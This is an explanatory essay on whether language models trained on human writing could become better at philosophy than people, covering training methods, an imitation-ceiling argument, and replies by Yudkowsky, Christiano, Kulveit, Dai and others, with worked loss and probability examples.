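# Whether AI trained on human philosophy can become better at it than humans

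## How language models learn from human writing

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes them little by little as the model processes an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. The model's knowledge comes from this training, not from developers writing it in by hand. Some of the writing is philosophy. People disagree about whether a model trained this way could become better at philosophy than the people it learned from, and much of the dispute depends on details of the training.

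### Predicting the next word

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces are called tokens; a token is a word or part of a word. Take the sentence "Free will is compatible with determinism." It states the view philosophers call compatibilism, that a person can act freely even if earlier events fix everything that happens. The model receives "Free will is" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks at the word that did come next, "compatible", and computes a penalty called the loss:

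loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If the model gave "compatible" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61. The program works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next token. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is the one that occurs in it (Vassar College teaching slides, 2025).

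Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies with which people write things, and the truth of what they write matters only so far as it affects those frequencies. Suppose that 60% of the passages containing "Free will is" continue with "compatible" and 40% with "incompatible" (invented figures). A model that gives "compatible" the probability p, and "incompatible" the rest, has an average loss of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. A model that was nearly sure of compatibilism, at p = 0.99, would average about 1.85 whether or not compatibilism is true.

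These frequencies depend on all the preceding text, though. In pretraining, the model often has tens of thousands of earlier tokens, and sometimes up to a million, according to Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), and all of them can affect the prediction. Twenty pages into a paper attacking compatibilism, the best prediction after "Free will is" will be "incompatible", whatever most other authors say. So the model learns which continuations go with which kinds of passage, rather than one averaged opinion about free will.

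A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Boris the Brave describes it as able to continue sentences convincingly, if not always accurately. This makes it awkward to consult. If someone types in "What is the best objection to compatibilism?", it may answer, or it may produce more exam questions, since such questions often appear in lists of them.

Knowing a model's training task isn't enough to infer how it makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing arithmetic needn't think about either. The essay also cites Anthropic researchers who looked inside Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break. They found a geometrical mechanism for comparing quantities, such as the number of characters already in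 the line, rather than a simple table of which tokens tend to follow which. This doesn't show that a model reasons well about free will, but it does mean that "it only predicts the next word" describes the task that shaped the model without specifying what the model had to develop to do it.

Temperature controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most probable one. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model with the 60–40 split writes "compatible" 60% of the time. This rises to 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. At 2 the split is 55–45, and at very high temperatures every word is almost equally likely. Changing the temperature doesn't change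 the model's weights. Someone who saw only the output at temperature 0 would take the model for a committed compatibilist, even though its original probabilities are 60–40.

### Training after pretraining

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It turns a base model into one that answers questions, and it takes three main forms.

One method is training on examples, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to predict those answers, usually with the same kind of loss as before. UT Austin's course slides describe the aim as imitating a demonstrated style. The model is still copying, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

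Language models also learn from human ratings. The model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them. In the classic version, a second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With either method, raters have to recognise the better answer but need not be able to write it. But the model learns what raters prefer, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview written for engineers, lists the narrow population of raters as a limitation of training on human ratings. In philosophy, raters may also prefer a fluent bad argument to a clumsy good one.

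The third form is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training program changes it to do more of what scored well. (Training on ratings often uses reinforcement learning too, with predicted human preference as the score.) The source of the score has changed most in recent years. Liu and Qian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give particular attention to training with "verifiable rewards", where a program can check the result. In a common procedure, which *WildTrace* (2026) sets out, the model answers the same question several times and training compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a mathematics problem has a known answer and the model, without being shown a worked solution, makes eight attempts, of which two are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above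 the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more probable and the reasoning in the wrong ones less probable.

This kind of training became important only recently. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers mainly scaled up pretraining between 2020 and 2023, adding very little other training, and in 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning that teaches models to write out chains of reasoning. Models learn slowly this way because a long attempt at a mathematics problem may receive only a single score at the end, whereas pretraining gives them something to learn from at every token.

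Current models have typically had all three forms; *WildTrace* describes examples, preferences and reinforcement learning as the usual components of a modern recipe. "Trained on human text" was therefore a fair summary of a leading model in 2021, but today it describes only the first stage, and even there models may have edited the human text. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part II*, had language models inspect academic web text for faults, write cleaning instructions, carry them out and grade the results, over 30 rounds for each category of text. This cut 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A small model trained on the cleaned text averaged about four points higher across 18 benchmarks than one trained on the raw text.

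### What philosophical competence is

Philosophical competence is skill at drawing distinctions, finding objections and counterexamples, and judging which argument succeeds. It is separate from holding any particular view.

Philosophers have used all of these skills in the debate over free will. Many people find it obvious that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Unknown to Jones, a man named Black stands ready to force that decision if Jones shows any sign of deciding differently. Jones never does, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. The case depends on the distinction between lacking alternatives and acting because one lacks them. Later philosophers, including Robert Kane and David Widerker,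 objected that Black needs some way to know what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility need not grant that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones could have decided otherwise.

A person can follow every step of this very well and reach either conclusion, so one cannot measure a model's competence by whether it agrees with most philosophers, or with the examiner. Producing Frankfurt's example on request does not show much either, since the example appears in textbooks and a great many papers. Competence shows in how a model handles an argument that is new to it. The last of the skills, judgement, is the hardest to grade in a machine, because readers can often agree that an objection is new and relevant while disagreeing about whether it succeeds. It is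 hard to grade in a colleague for much the same reason.

### Philosophy as something to learn from text

The training data contains little philosophy. *The Pile* (2021), an early public training collection of 825 gibibytes, drew 2.4 of them from PhilPapers, an archive of philosophy papers. That came to 0.38% of the training mix, even though the compilers included the papers twice. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small collection deliberately weighted towards textbooks and literature, in which a similar archive supplied 0.74% of the tokens. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web text into 24 topics, including sports and fitness (7.3%) and religion (4.8%), but not philosophy. These figures leave out the philosophical argument in blogs, sermons, court rulings and internet forums. They also may not hold for today's leading models, whose makers mostly don't disclose the composition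 of their data.

A small share of the training data is not a great obstacle by itself. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Essential-Web v1.0* that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, the huge public archive of web pages from which most training collections start, and models have become very good at mathematics. But researchers put great effort into extracting that mathematics. Hojel and colleagues describe one collection that holds 264 billion tokens of web mathematics, and they built their own filtered sets for mathematics, code, medicine and the sciences, but not for philosophy.

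Anyone who wanted to train a model on good philosophy would first have to decide which philosophy is good. The web has journal articles on free will, but far more undergraduate essays and forum arguments. Hojel and colleagues had models label web pages by subject, depth of reasoning, technical correctness and nine other features, and measured how well the labels from different models agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a random sample, the model that agreed best with the two reference models reached 0.92 for broad subject but only 0.60 for technical correctness, its lowest figure on any feature. Judging whether a page is correct is much harder than identifying its subject. The researchers' description of the top grade for correctness also mentions formal proofs and precise calculations, which a good essay on responsibility would not normally contain.

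Even good texts can be hard for language models to learn from. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from scratch on 5.4 trillion tokens with the scientific material removed, then continued the training with scientific books and papers. The models learned almost nothing from the raw expert texts, even after filtering. The likely reason is that experts write for one another and skip steps. When stronger models rewrote the texts to fill in the missing reasoning and explain the terms, the larger model beat its baseline by 8.4 points on questions drawn from scientific literature that the researchers had held back. The study did not cover philosophy, but a journal article about Frankfurt's example also assumes familiarity with decades of earlier arguments, so the same problem very likely arises. Rewriting is riskier in philosophy, because filling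 in the missing steps of an argument requires knowing what the missing premise is, and quite often that is what the philosophers are arguing about.

The remaining difficulty, probably the most serious, is that many philosophical questions lack checkable answers, meaning answers that a program or an agreed procedure can mark right or wrong. Some do have them. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from premises written in formal logic, and a reader can look up what Kant wrote on a given page. But no such procedure settles whether Frankfurt's example works, and professional philosophers remain divided on many of their central questions. (Whether this sets philosophy's methods apart from those of the sciences is also disputed.) Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't train a model directly on such questions, although skill learned on checkable problems might carry over to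 them. If it doesn't, a model has to learn philosophical judgement from texts, demonstrations and ratings, nearly all of which ultimately come from people.

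## The argument that imitation limits philosophical ability

If a model gets its philosophical judgement from human texts, demonstrations and ratings, then people may set an upper limit on how good that judgement can become. Such a limit is an imitation ceiling: a supposed maximum on an ability that a system learns only by copying people who have it. Several writers have defended some version of the idea, though rarely as an explicit argument and not always with philosophy in mind. Spelled out, it runs like this:

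1. Pretraining, demonstrations and human ratings train a model to produce what people have written or would approve of.
2. A system that learns an ability only in this way cannot become better at it than those people.
3. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers cannot train a model directly on most philosophical questions, because those questions have no checkable answers.
4. Skill that a model gains on checkable problems, such as mathematical ones, does not carry over to philosophy.
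5. So a model that learns in these ways cannot become better at philosophy than the people it learned from.

People who accept this argument usually add that the model will adopt human mistakes, which assumes that humans make many of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has written about AI and philosophy for over a decade. In a reply to Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, including many of the ways people do it, because philosophers disagree so much. This inference doesn't require knowing who is wrong. For example, if the question of free will has an answer, then either the compatibilists or their opponents are mistaken, and both groups are large.

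In the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai cites the popularity of "two-boxing" among professional philosophers as a sign that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Two-boxers take both because the contents are already fixed. One-boxers reply that people who take only the closed box tend to leave with a million dollars. Many decision theorists would say that Dai is mistaken about this problem, so the example is better evidence that one side is wrong than that the two-boxers are.

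### When the majority is wrong

The best support for premise 2 is a piece of arithmetic. Keep the invented 60–40 split between "compatible" and "incompatible", and suppose that the minority is right. A model that reports the split has the lowest possible average loss, about 0.67. Now suppose that a model has somehow worked out the truth and gives "incompatible" a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is

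−0.6 ln 0.01 − 0.4 ln 0.99 ≈ 2.77

which is about four times as high. Pretraining penalises this model for being right, and changes its weights until its confidence in the true answer has fallen to 40%. A slight preference for the truth costs something too: a model that gave the right answer 60% would have a loss of about 0.75. Ten times as much text with the same split wouldn't help, since the lowest loss would still be at 40%. Lowering the temperature makes things worse, and at 0 the model never gives the right answer.

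This shows that pretraining doesn't reward a model for stating an unpopular truth, but the model may still be able to find one. A model may need to follow the argument of a careful paper against compatibilism to predict its next paragraph, and if it can follow arguments on both sides, it may have much of what it needs to compare them. The 60–40 split is also only an average. If most of the authors who discuss Frankfurt's example at length were incompatibilists, a user could ask the model to write like them.

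Even if a model has learned to do good philosophy, developers or users would still have to know which philosophers to have it emulate, a problem Dai raised in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. This is a problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Dai also worried that training on human ratings might remove the ability by favouring arguments that look good to the user.

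### Four different ceilings

"Those people" in premise 2 could mean the average writer, the best writer or all writers together. The premise could also be about the methods people use rather than what they have written so far. These four readings imply different limits on AI's philosophical ability, and evidence against one limit may not rule out another.

It is implausible that imitation strictly limits models to the level of the average writer, because a model fits its predictions to the kind of text it is continuing. Such a limit would mean that models do philosophy about as well as a typical text on the subject, which might be an undergraduate essay or a forum post. Hardly anyone defends this view outright. Dai comes closest when he lists the large amount of unhelpful material labelled "philosophy" among the obstacles to training.

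The best-writer version is more natural for anyone who thinks of training as copying examples, since a model can't copy anything better than the best example. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats this level as a starting point. He proposes training on philosophy by the most able humans, then having the most able human judges evaluate work they could not have produced, and then developing ways to supervise work that even those judges can't evaluate. The second step matters for premise 2 because, if people can recognise a good argument that none of them would have thought of, ratings put the ceiling at the level of the best judge, which may be well above that of the best writer.

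In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human judgements usually puts an impenetrable ceiling on a system's performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the judges underrate. Their example is an expert who approves or rejects a proposed action before seeing its consequences. Philosophers have underrated good work often enough to make this a real worry. David Hume complained that his *Treatise of Human Nature*, now among the most studied books in philosophy, "fell dead-born from the press". A model trained on ratings from readers in 1740 might have learned to avoid producing work like it.

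Silver and Sutton mostly have a higher limit in mind, set by everything that people have written. They grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but argue that existing human data can't capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside current human understanding. Sutton made a similar point in a talk, where he showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, the video was meant to show that people generate new knowledge through experience and that language models still can't. The claim about language models is now out of date, because they have produced new mathematics. But those models have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't refute the claim about imitation alone.

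The argument from missing data has a gap, because an insight can be absent from a body of text and still follow from it. Frankfurt didn't need an experiment to find the counterexample he published in 1969. The principle he attacked was familiar, and so was the practice of testing principles against invented cases. In the seventeenth century, John Locke had even described a closely related case, in which a man willingly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Everything necessary was in print by 1968. Anyone who thinks a model can't go beyond the sum of what people have written has to say that a model trained only on text from before 1969 would not have come up with the example, and has to explain what Frankfurt had that the model would lack.

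The highest of the four ceilings concerns methods. A model might go beyond every conclusion in its training data but still reason only in ways it learned from people. Given enough time, it could reach whatever those ways of reasoning can reach, but nothing else. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with a history of physics. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that objects and natural forces have spirits. An AI trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have given a theistic explanation, one trained on the thought of 300 years ago a Newtonian explanation, and one trained on the thought of 50 years ago an explanation from quantum mechanics. In their account, people got past each of these by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and an AI that can't do the same will become an "echo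 chamber" of what people already believe.

This fits physics better than philosophy. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a system of logic that could represent the difference between "everyone admires someone" and "someone is admired by everyone", which Aristotle's logic, the standard for two thousand years, could not do properly. Frege's system changed how many philosophers work, and he developed it by thinking about the foundations of arithmetic, without running an experiment. So people have sometimes improved their methods of thought by thinking. But Frege did not learn by predicting the next word, and his example doesn't show whether a system that learned only from the logic books of 1878 could have done the same.

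Silver and Sutton don't discuss philosophy, and their remedy would be hard to apply to it. They want AI systems to learn from "grounded" rewards, which are signals that come from the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. There is no comparable way to measure whether Jones is responsible in Frankfurt's example. If their diagnosis is right, philosophy should be among the last subjects in which AI surpasses people.

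Bentham's Bulldog is less worried that imitating human methods will limit AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger concedes that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, which makes it less clear how an AI would come to know them. But he argues that people presumably know some things about philosophy, and that an AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows them to. If so, an AI could apply the same methods with far more time and patience than any philosopher has. Dai's worry about wrong ways of doing philosophy is a direct objection, since an AI that mimics philosophers would copy their bad methods along with the good ones.

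Carlsmith raises another possibility, that some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, have no answers that are correct independently of how humans reason. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. For these questions, human ways of reasoning would be the standard of success, and a system that departed from them would be doing something else. An AI could still do better than any living philosopher by getting closer to what people would conclude if they thought for longer and made fewer mistakes.

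### Why philosophy might be a special case

Premises 3 and 4 concern how philosophy differs from subjects in which AI has improved quickly. Dai's best-known statement of the difference is a comparison in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024). At the time, image generators were notoriously bad at hands, drawing four fingers, six fingers or two thumbs in otherwise impressive pictures. The explanations Dai had seen included that hands take up a tiny, blurry part of most photographs, that any one picture hides much of the hand, and that developers hadn't collected enough good examples.

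Dai expected hands to be a fairly easy problem in the long run, and newer image generators do mostly get them right. He then went through the same factors for philosophy:

| | Drawing hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training examples are scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Many of the available examples are unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small share of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly make more good examples | Yes | No |
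| People have a good explicit understanding of the principles | Yes | No |
| People can easily recognise success | Yes | No |

The top half of the table is weak evidence for a ceiling, since models became very good at mathematics even though it makes up a tiny share of the web. The bottom half is stronger evidence, because in those rows philosophy differs from both hands and mathematics. Anyone can photograph more hands or count the fingers in a picture, and a program can check a formal proof.

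Since Dai wrote, the problem has shifted from a scarcity of examples to picking out good ones to train on, because a language model can now produce unlimited essays on free will. Picking them out requires recognising success. The "No" in the last row is a little too blunt, because readers agree more easily that an objection is new than that it succeeds. If the ceiling exists, it probably limits judgement more than the ability to find objections and counterexamples.

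Philosophers also disagree about what good philosophy is. A reader of Dai's essay imagined a model trained to write like Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher whose admirers and critics disagree about what even counts as an argument. Analytic philosophers, who value explicit definitions and step-by-step reasoning, would call its output bad philosophy, and followers of Derrida's tradition would say the same about a model trained on analytic papers. Dai replied that he hoped to understand both traditions well enough to decide what to do next. Failing that, he guessed, AI developers would filter the training data according to their own taste while "everyone else hopes for the best".

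### Copying philosophers or understanding philosophy

Premise 2 applies only to systems that learn by copying, and Dai has long been interested in systems that learn philosophy in other ways. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) considers how the builders of a very powerful AI could deal with unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve the problems themselves and program in the answers, but then they would have to foresee every philosophical question the AI might face. They could build what Dai calls a black-box metaphilosophical AI, which uses the minds of human philosophers to answer such questions without its builders understanding what doing philosophy consists of. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.) Or they could build a white-box one, by understanding philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm.

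A pocket calculator is a white box in this sense. Its designers understood arithmetic and built a circuit that performs it, so it doesn't make the mistakes that people make. A machine trained to predict what schoolchildren write after "17 × 24 =" would learn their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Dai wants a comparable understanding of philosophy, meaning a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, much as decision theory studies how people ought to decide rather than how they do. An AI built on such a theory could improve on human philosophy, and people who found the theory convincing would have a reason to trust the AI's conclusions. Nobody has such a theory. Dai wrote in 2013 that few people had tried to develop one, so there was no strong evidence that the task was beyond human ability, but he saw no progress either. Ten years later he reported that he wasn't making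 much progress himself.

Present language models are much closer to the black box, but they learn from what philosophers wrote rather than from access to their minds. Dai thinks this difference may leave a model worse at philosophy than the people it copies. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer indefinitely. The computer has solved a problem once it settles on the right answer for good, but an observer can never be sure that this has happened. Someone who doesn't understand the computer might try to train a copy on its visible output. This is hard or impossible if the output doesn't reveal some of the computer's internal states, and the person would have no good way to tell whether the copy will end up with the same answers.

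Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. A philosopher proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and is changed by this work in ways that affect how they later propose and evaluate. For instance, someone who has absorbed Frankfurt's example may look for hidden interveners in other cases more readily and have less trust in the intuition that responsibility requires alternatives. Their next paper will contain an objection but may not describe that change. Dai suspects that a model could learn to evaluate arguments reasonably well. He expects it to struggle to learn how philosophers propose arguments, because there are too few examples, and how they change, because the change is invisible.

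Dai's argument gives a reason to doubt that imitation is easy but doesn't prove that it fails, and in 2023 Dai himself said he wasn't sure how strong the argument was. Qin and colleagues' finding that models learn little from raw expert writing, in which authors skip steps, gives it some support. But changes in a philosopher's thinking leave traces, such as differences between earlier and later papers, and representing those changes would help a model predict the papers. Dai's account also predates models that learn by trial and error to write out long chains of reasoning, without depending on human examples for every step.

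One part of Dai's 2013 case against black-box AI now looks wrong. He thought such an AI would need superhuman power before it could solve philosophical problems, which would make it impossible to test safely. Anyone can question today's models about free will, though a person who can't recognise good philosophy still won't learn much from the answers.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about AIs' philosophical ability, though not about whether they will use it as people would want. He thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably become capable of good human-like philosophy by default, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at philosophy. That is true, but it doesn't answer the imitation argument, which casts doubt on whether the present kind of training can produce such an AI. Dai fears that AIs will surpass people in most subjects while their philosophy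 lags behind or becomes distorted. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him in 2026 on topics including whether such a lag is inevitable.

### Which premises the evidence has to test

Premise 1 is a fair description of pretraining and of training on examples and ratings. Premise 3 is fairly secure, since it is only the claim that most philosophical questions have no agreed method for marking answers. Premises 2 and 4 are more open to dispute.

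A single clear case of a model that learned only from weaker sources and outperformed all of them would refute premise 2 as a general claim about the best writer. It wouldn't settle whether the same can happen in philosophy, because the gain might depend on pooling, which means combining many people's judgements so that their separate errors cancel. Pooling doesn't remove errors that many people make for the same reason, and in the 60–40 example it would only make the wrong answer more secure. So it matters whether philosophers' mistakes are mostly independent or mostly shared. Assessing whether models can pass the higher ceilings requires different evidence, about whether they can produce ideas that no one had written down and ways of reasoning that no one had taught them.

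Premise 4 is about generalisation, meaning good performance on cases unlike those in the training data. The most direct test would be for philosophers to compare arguments on questions like Frankfurt's, written by a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, without knowing which version wrote which. If the later version finds better objections and judges them more soundly, premise 4 is false, and the argument fails even if premise 2 is true.

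## Theoretical arguments that a predictor can surpass the authors it predicts

According to premise 2, a system that learns an ability only by copying people can't become better at it than they are. The best-known reply is that pretraining isn't really copying. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that a model in training has to predict the word that a particular author wrote next, and that this can take more intelligence than the author needed to write it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models. Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.)

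### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list on some web page in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Suppose a line reads:

8633 = 89 × 97

The author of the line "8633 = 89 × 97" could write it by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that has received only "8633 =" has to find the factors. The smaller one must be one of the 24 primes below the square root of 8633, which is about 93. A model that uses only this fact can do no better than give each of those primes a probability of 1/24. If each prime is one token, its loss on "89" is ln 24, or about 3.18, while a model that can factorise has a loss close to zero. So training rewards factorising, which for large numbers is much harder than multiplying. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second,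 but recovering them from the product is so difficult that much of the internet's encryption has relied on nobody being able to do it.

If each line gave the primes first, as in "89 × 97 = 8633", the model would only have to guess which primes the author would pick and then multiply them. The lowest possible loss on the whole line is the same in either order, because the line contains the same information, but reaching it takes much more computation when the product comes first.

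Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factorise large numbers. He uses the example to argue that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the author. The same applies to more ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper records how an experiment came out, and a news story records what happened on a certain day, often to the writer's surprise.

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, using the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws that govern the planets. Johannes Kepler later used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses. In the example, a model that has processed only texts from before 1602, none of them about Brahe, must predict each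 entry in his journal. It would do better if it could work out when Mars would appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the model that helped with this, whether or not Brahe understood it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) has a medical version, in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they don't understand. To predict reliably that a bat farmer with a cough will develop a fever, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

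*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No*, a short post that one reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* preferred to that essay, uses as its main example the many published games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Predicting those moves well requires superhuman chess ability, even if a human typed them in. The post recommends thinking of the internet's text as produced by the whole universe, with people doing the typing.

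These examples show that learning from human text doesn't in principle limit a model to human ability. In each, though, the author was recording something they did not decide.

### What a hard training task doesn't guarantee

Two researchers commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's essay accepted this conclusion but disputed how much follows from it. One was Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human ratings. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it.

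Christiano suggested testing this by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict the step-by-step thoughts of a person trying to work this out. If the imagined person's thoughts lead to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways, but that copying human steps would be the most useful for most economically valuable work. If that is also true of philosophy, a model could go beyond the conclusions in its training data and still be subject to the highest of the four ceilings, the one on methods.

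Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the training task means much when a model is nowhere near mastering it. He imagined rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the time without breaking the encryption, just by ignoring the message.

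Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, granted that predicting internet text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, but he objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is harder than being a human. He argued that brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, a theory Astral Codex Ten describes as "predictive coding", and that this task has no upper limit either. People still have limits because their brains have limited resources. Models have limited resources too, and what they learn depends on their design and on which improvements take few resources. In the discussion on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that a model can't get smarter than the text it imitates. Kulveit agreed that this idea is wrong.

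Kulveit's objection has some experimental support. As *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note, researchers have trained language models on the paths of orbiting bodies and found that the models failed to apply Newton's mechanics. One can predict a planet's path fairly well without knowing why the planet moves as it does. Astronomers did so for centuries with combinations of circles, and Kepler gave up his best circular theory because it missed Brahe's observations by about eight arcminutes, a quarter of the width of the full moon. A model trained on less exact data, or penalized less for so small an error, could learn to predict with circles and get no further.

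### What a predictor can work out and what it writes

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't necessarily write better philosophy than the people it learned from. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows you well enough to play you, including your mistakes, even if she wouldn't make them herself. If asked for an essay by a certain philosopher, the model would write what that philosopher would have written, errors included.

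Frege's later work shows how far his output could fall short of his ability. In 1893 he published the first volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, which aimed to derive arithmetic from a few logical axioms. One of them in effect guarantees that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In June 1902, when the second volume was already with the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Frege published the volume in 1903 with an afterword that admitted the contradiction and proposed a repair. Logicians later showed that the repair fails.

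A perfect predictor given the first volume and asked for the second would keep the flawed axiom throughout the main text, because Frege did. To write the afterword, it would have to produce a contradiction that Frege had missed for nine years, and then write the failed repair. Someone who stopped reading before the afterword could not tell this predictor from one that had never detected the problem.

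So premise 2 is false of what a predictor could in principle work out, but nearly true of what it writes when asked to continue a philosopher's text. Dai's worry about elicitation applies here in an extreme form, since the model might have the ability but its training would not reward showing it.

Kulveit doubts that real models would be much like the actress. He argues that random errors are mostly unpredictable, and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that leads to it. Suppose many philosophers accept a bad argument about free will because it switches between two meanings of "could have done otherwise". A model could predict this by noticing the ambiguity and estimating who would overlook it. It could also conflate the two meanings itself, which takes less work and gives equally good predictions. Pretraining favors the more intelligent method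 only if that method helps predict other texts, perhaps by philosophers who did notice the ambiguity.

A model could also have superhuman abilities while still writing worse than a person. In dxu and habryka's online dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asks whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched what people write. Habryka expects such a model to develop many vastly superhuman abilities, but the examples in the dialogue are memory for facts, speed at writing code, and next-token prediction, none of which is the same as judging an argument.

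Writing from left to right can widen the gap. A person adding a line to Yudkowsky's list would choose the primes first and then put their product at the front. A base model starts with something that looks like a product and then has to factorise it. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes this point about a similar list, in which each text follows a code computed from it. The commenter says the model would write a meaningless code and then an unrelated text. The same problem can arise in philosophy when an introduction promises a decisive objection. A human author usually had the objection before writing the introduction, but a base model may write the promise without having an objection. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can avoid this by finding the objection first.

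### Asking for a better text than anyone wrote

If the model has this ability, a user could try to elicit it by describing a better text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues examine this strategy in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists. In what they call conditioning, the model infers what kind of world would contain that text and predicts how the text continues.

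Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, at temperature 0, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.) The model first wrote that there is no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they labelled the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. They note that this shows only that the model was now predicting an article that claims to have a solution. The model had also received post-training, so it was not a pure predictor.

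A request for "The Problem of Free Will, Solved" would meet the same difficulty. Say that one text in 10,000 with such a title really contains a solution (all the figures here are invented). The user adds that fifty leading philosophers have endorsed it. Perhaps half of real solutions would get such endorsements, compared with one in a thousand of the other texts, most of them hoaxes or fiction. The odds that the text is a real solution are then

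(1/10,000) × (0.5/0.001) = 0.05

or about 5%. The best prediction is still that the text is no good. A further piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the odds to 25 to 1, or about 96%. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly suggest piling up observations, such as detailed technical reviews and cryptographically signed statements from experts, to rule out jokes and parodies.

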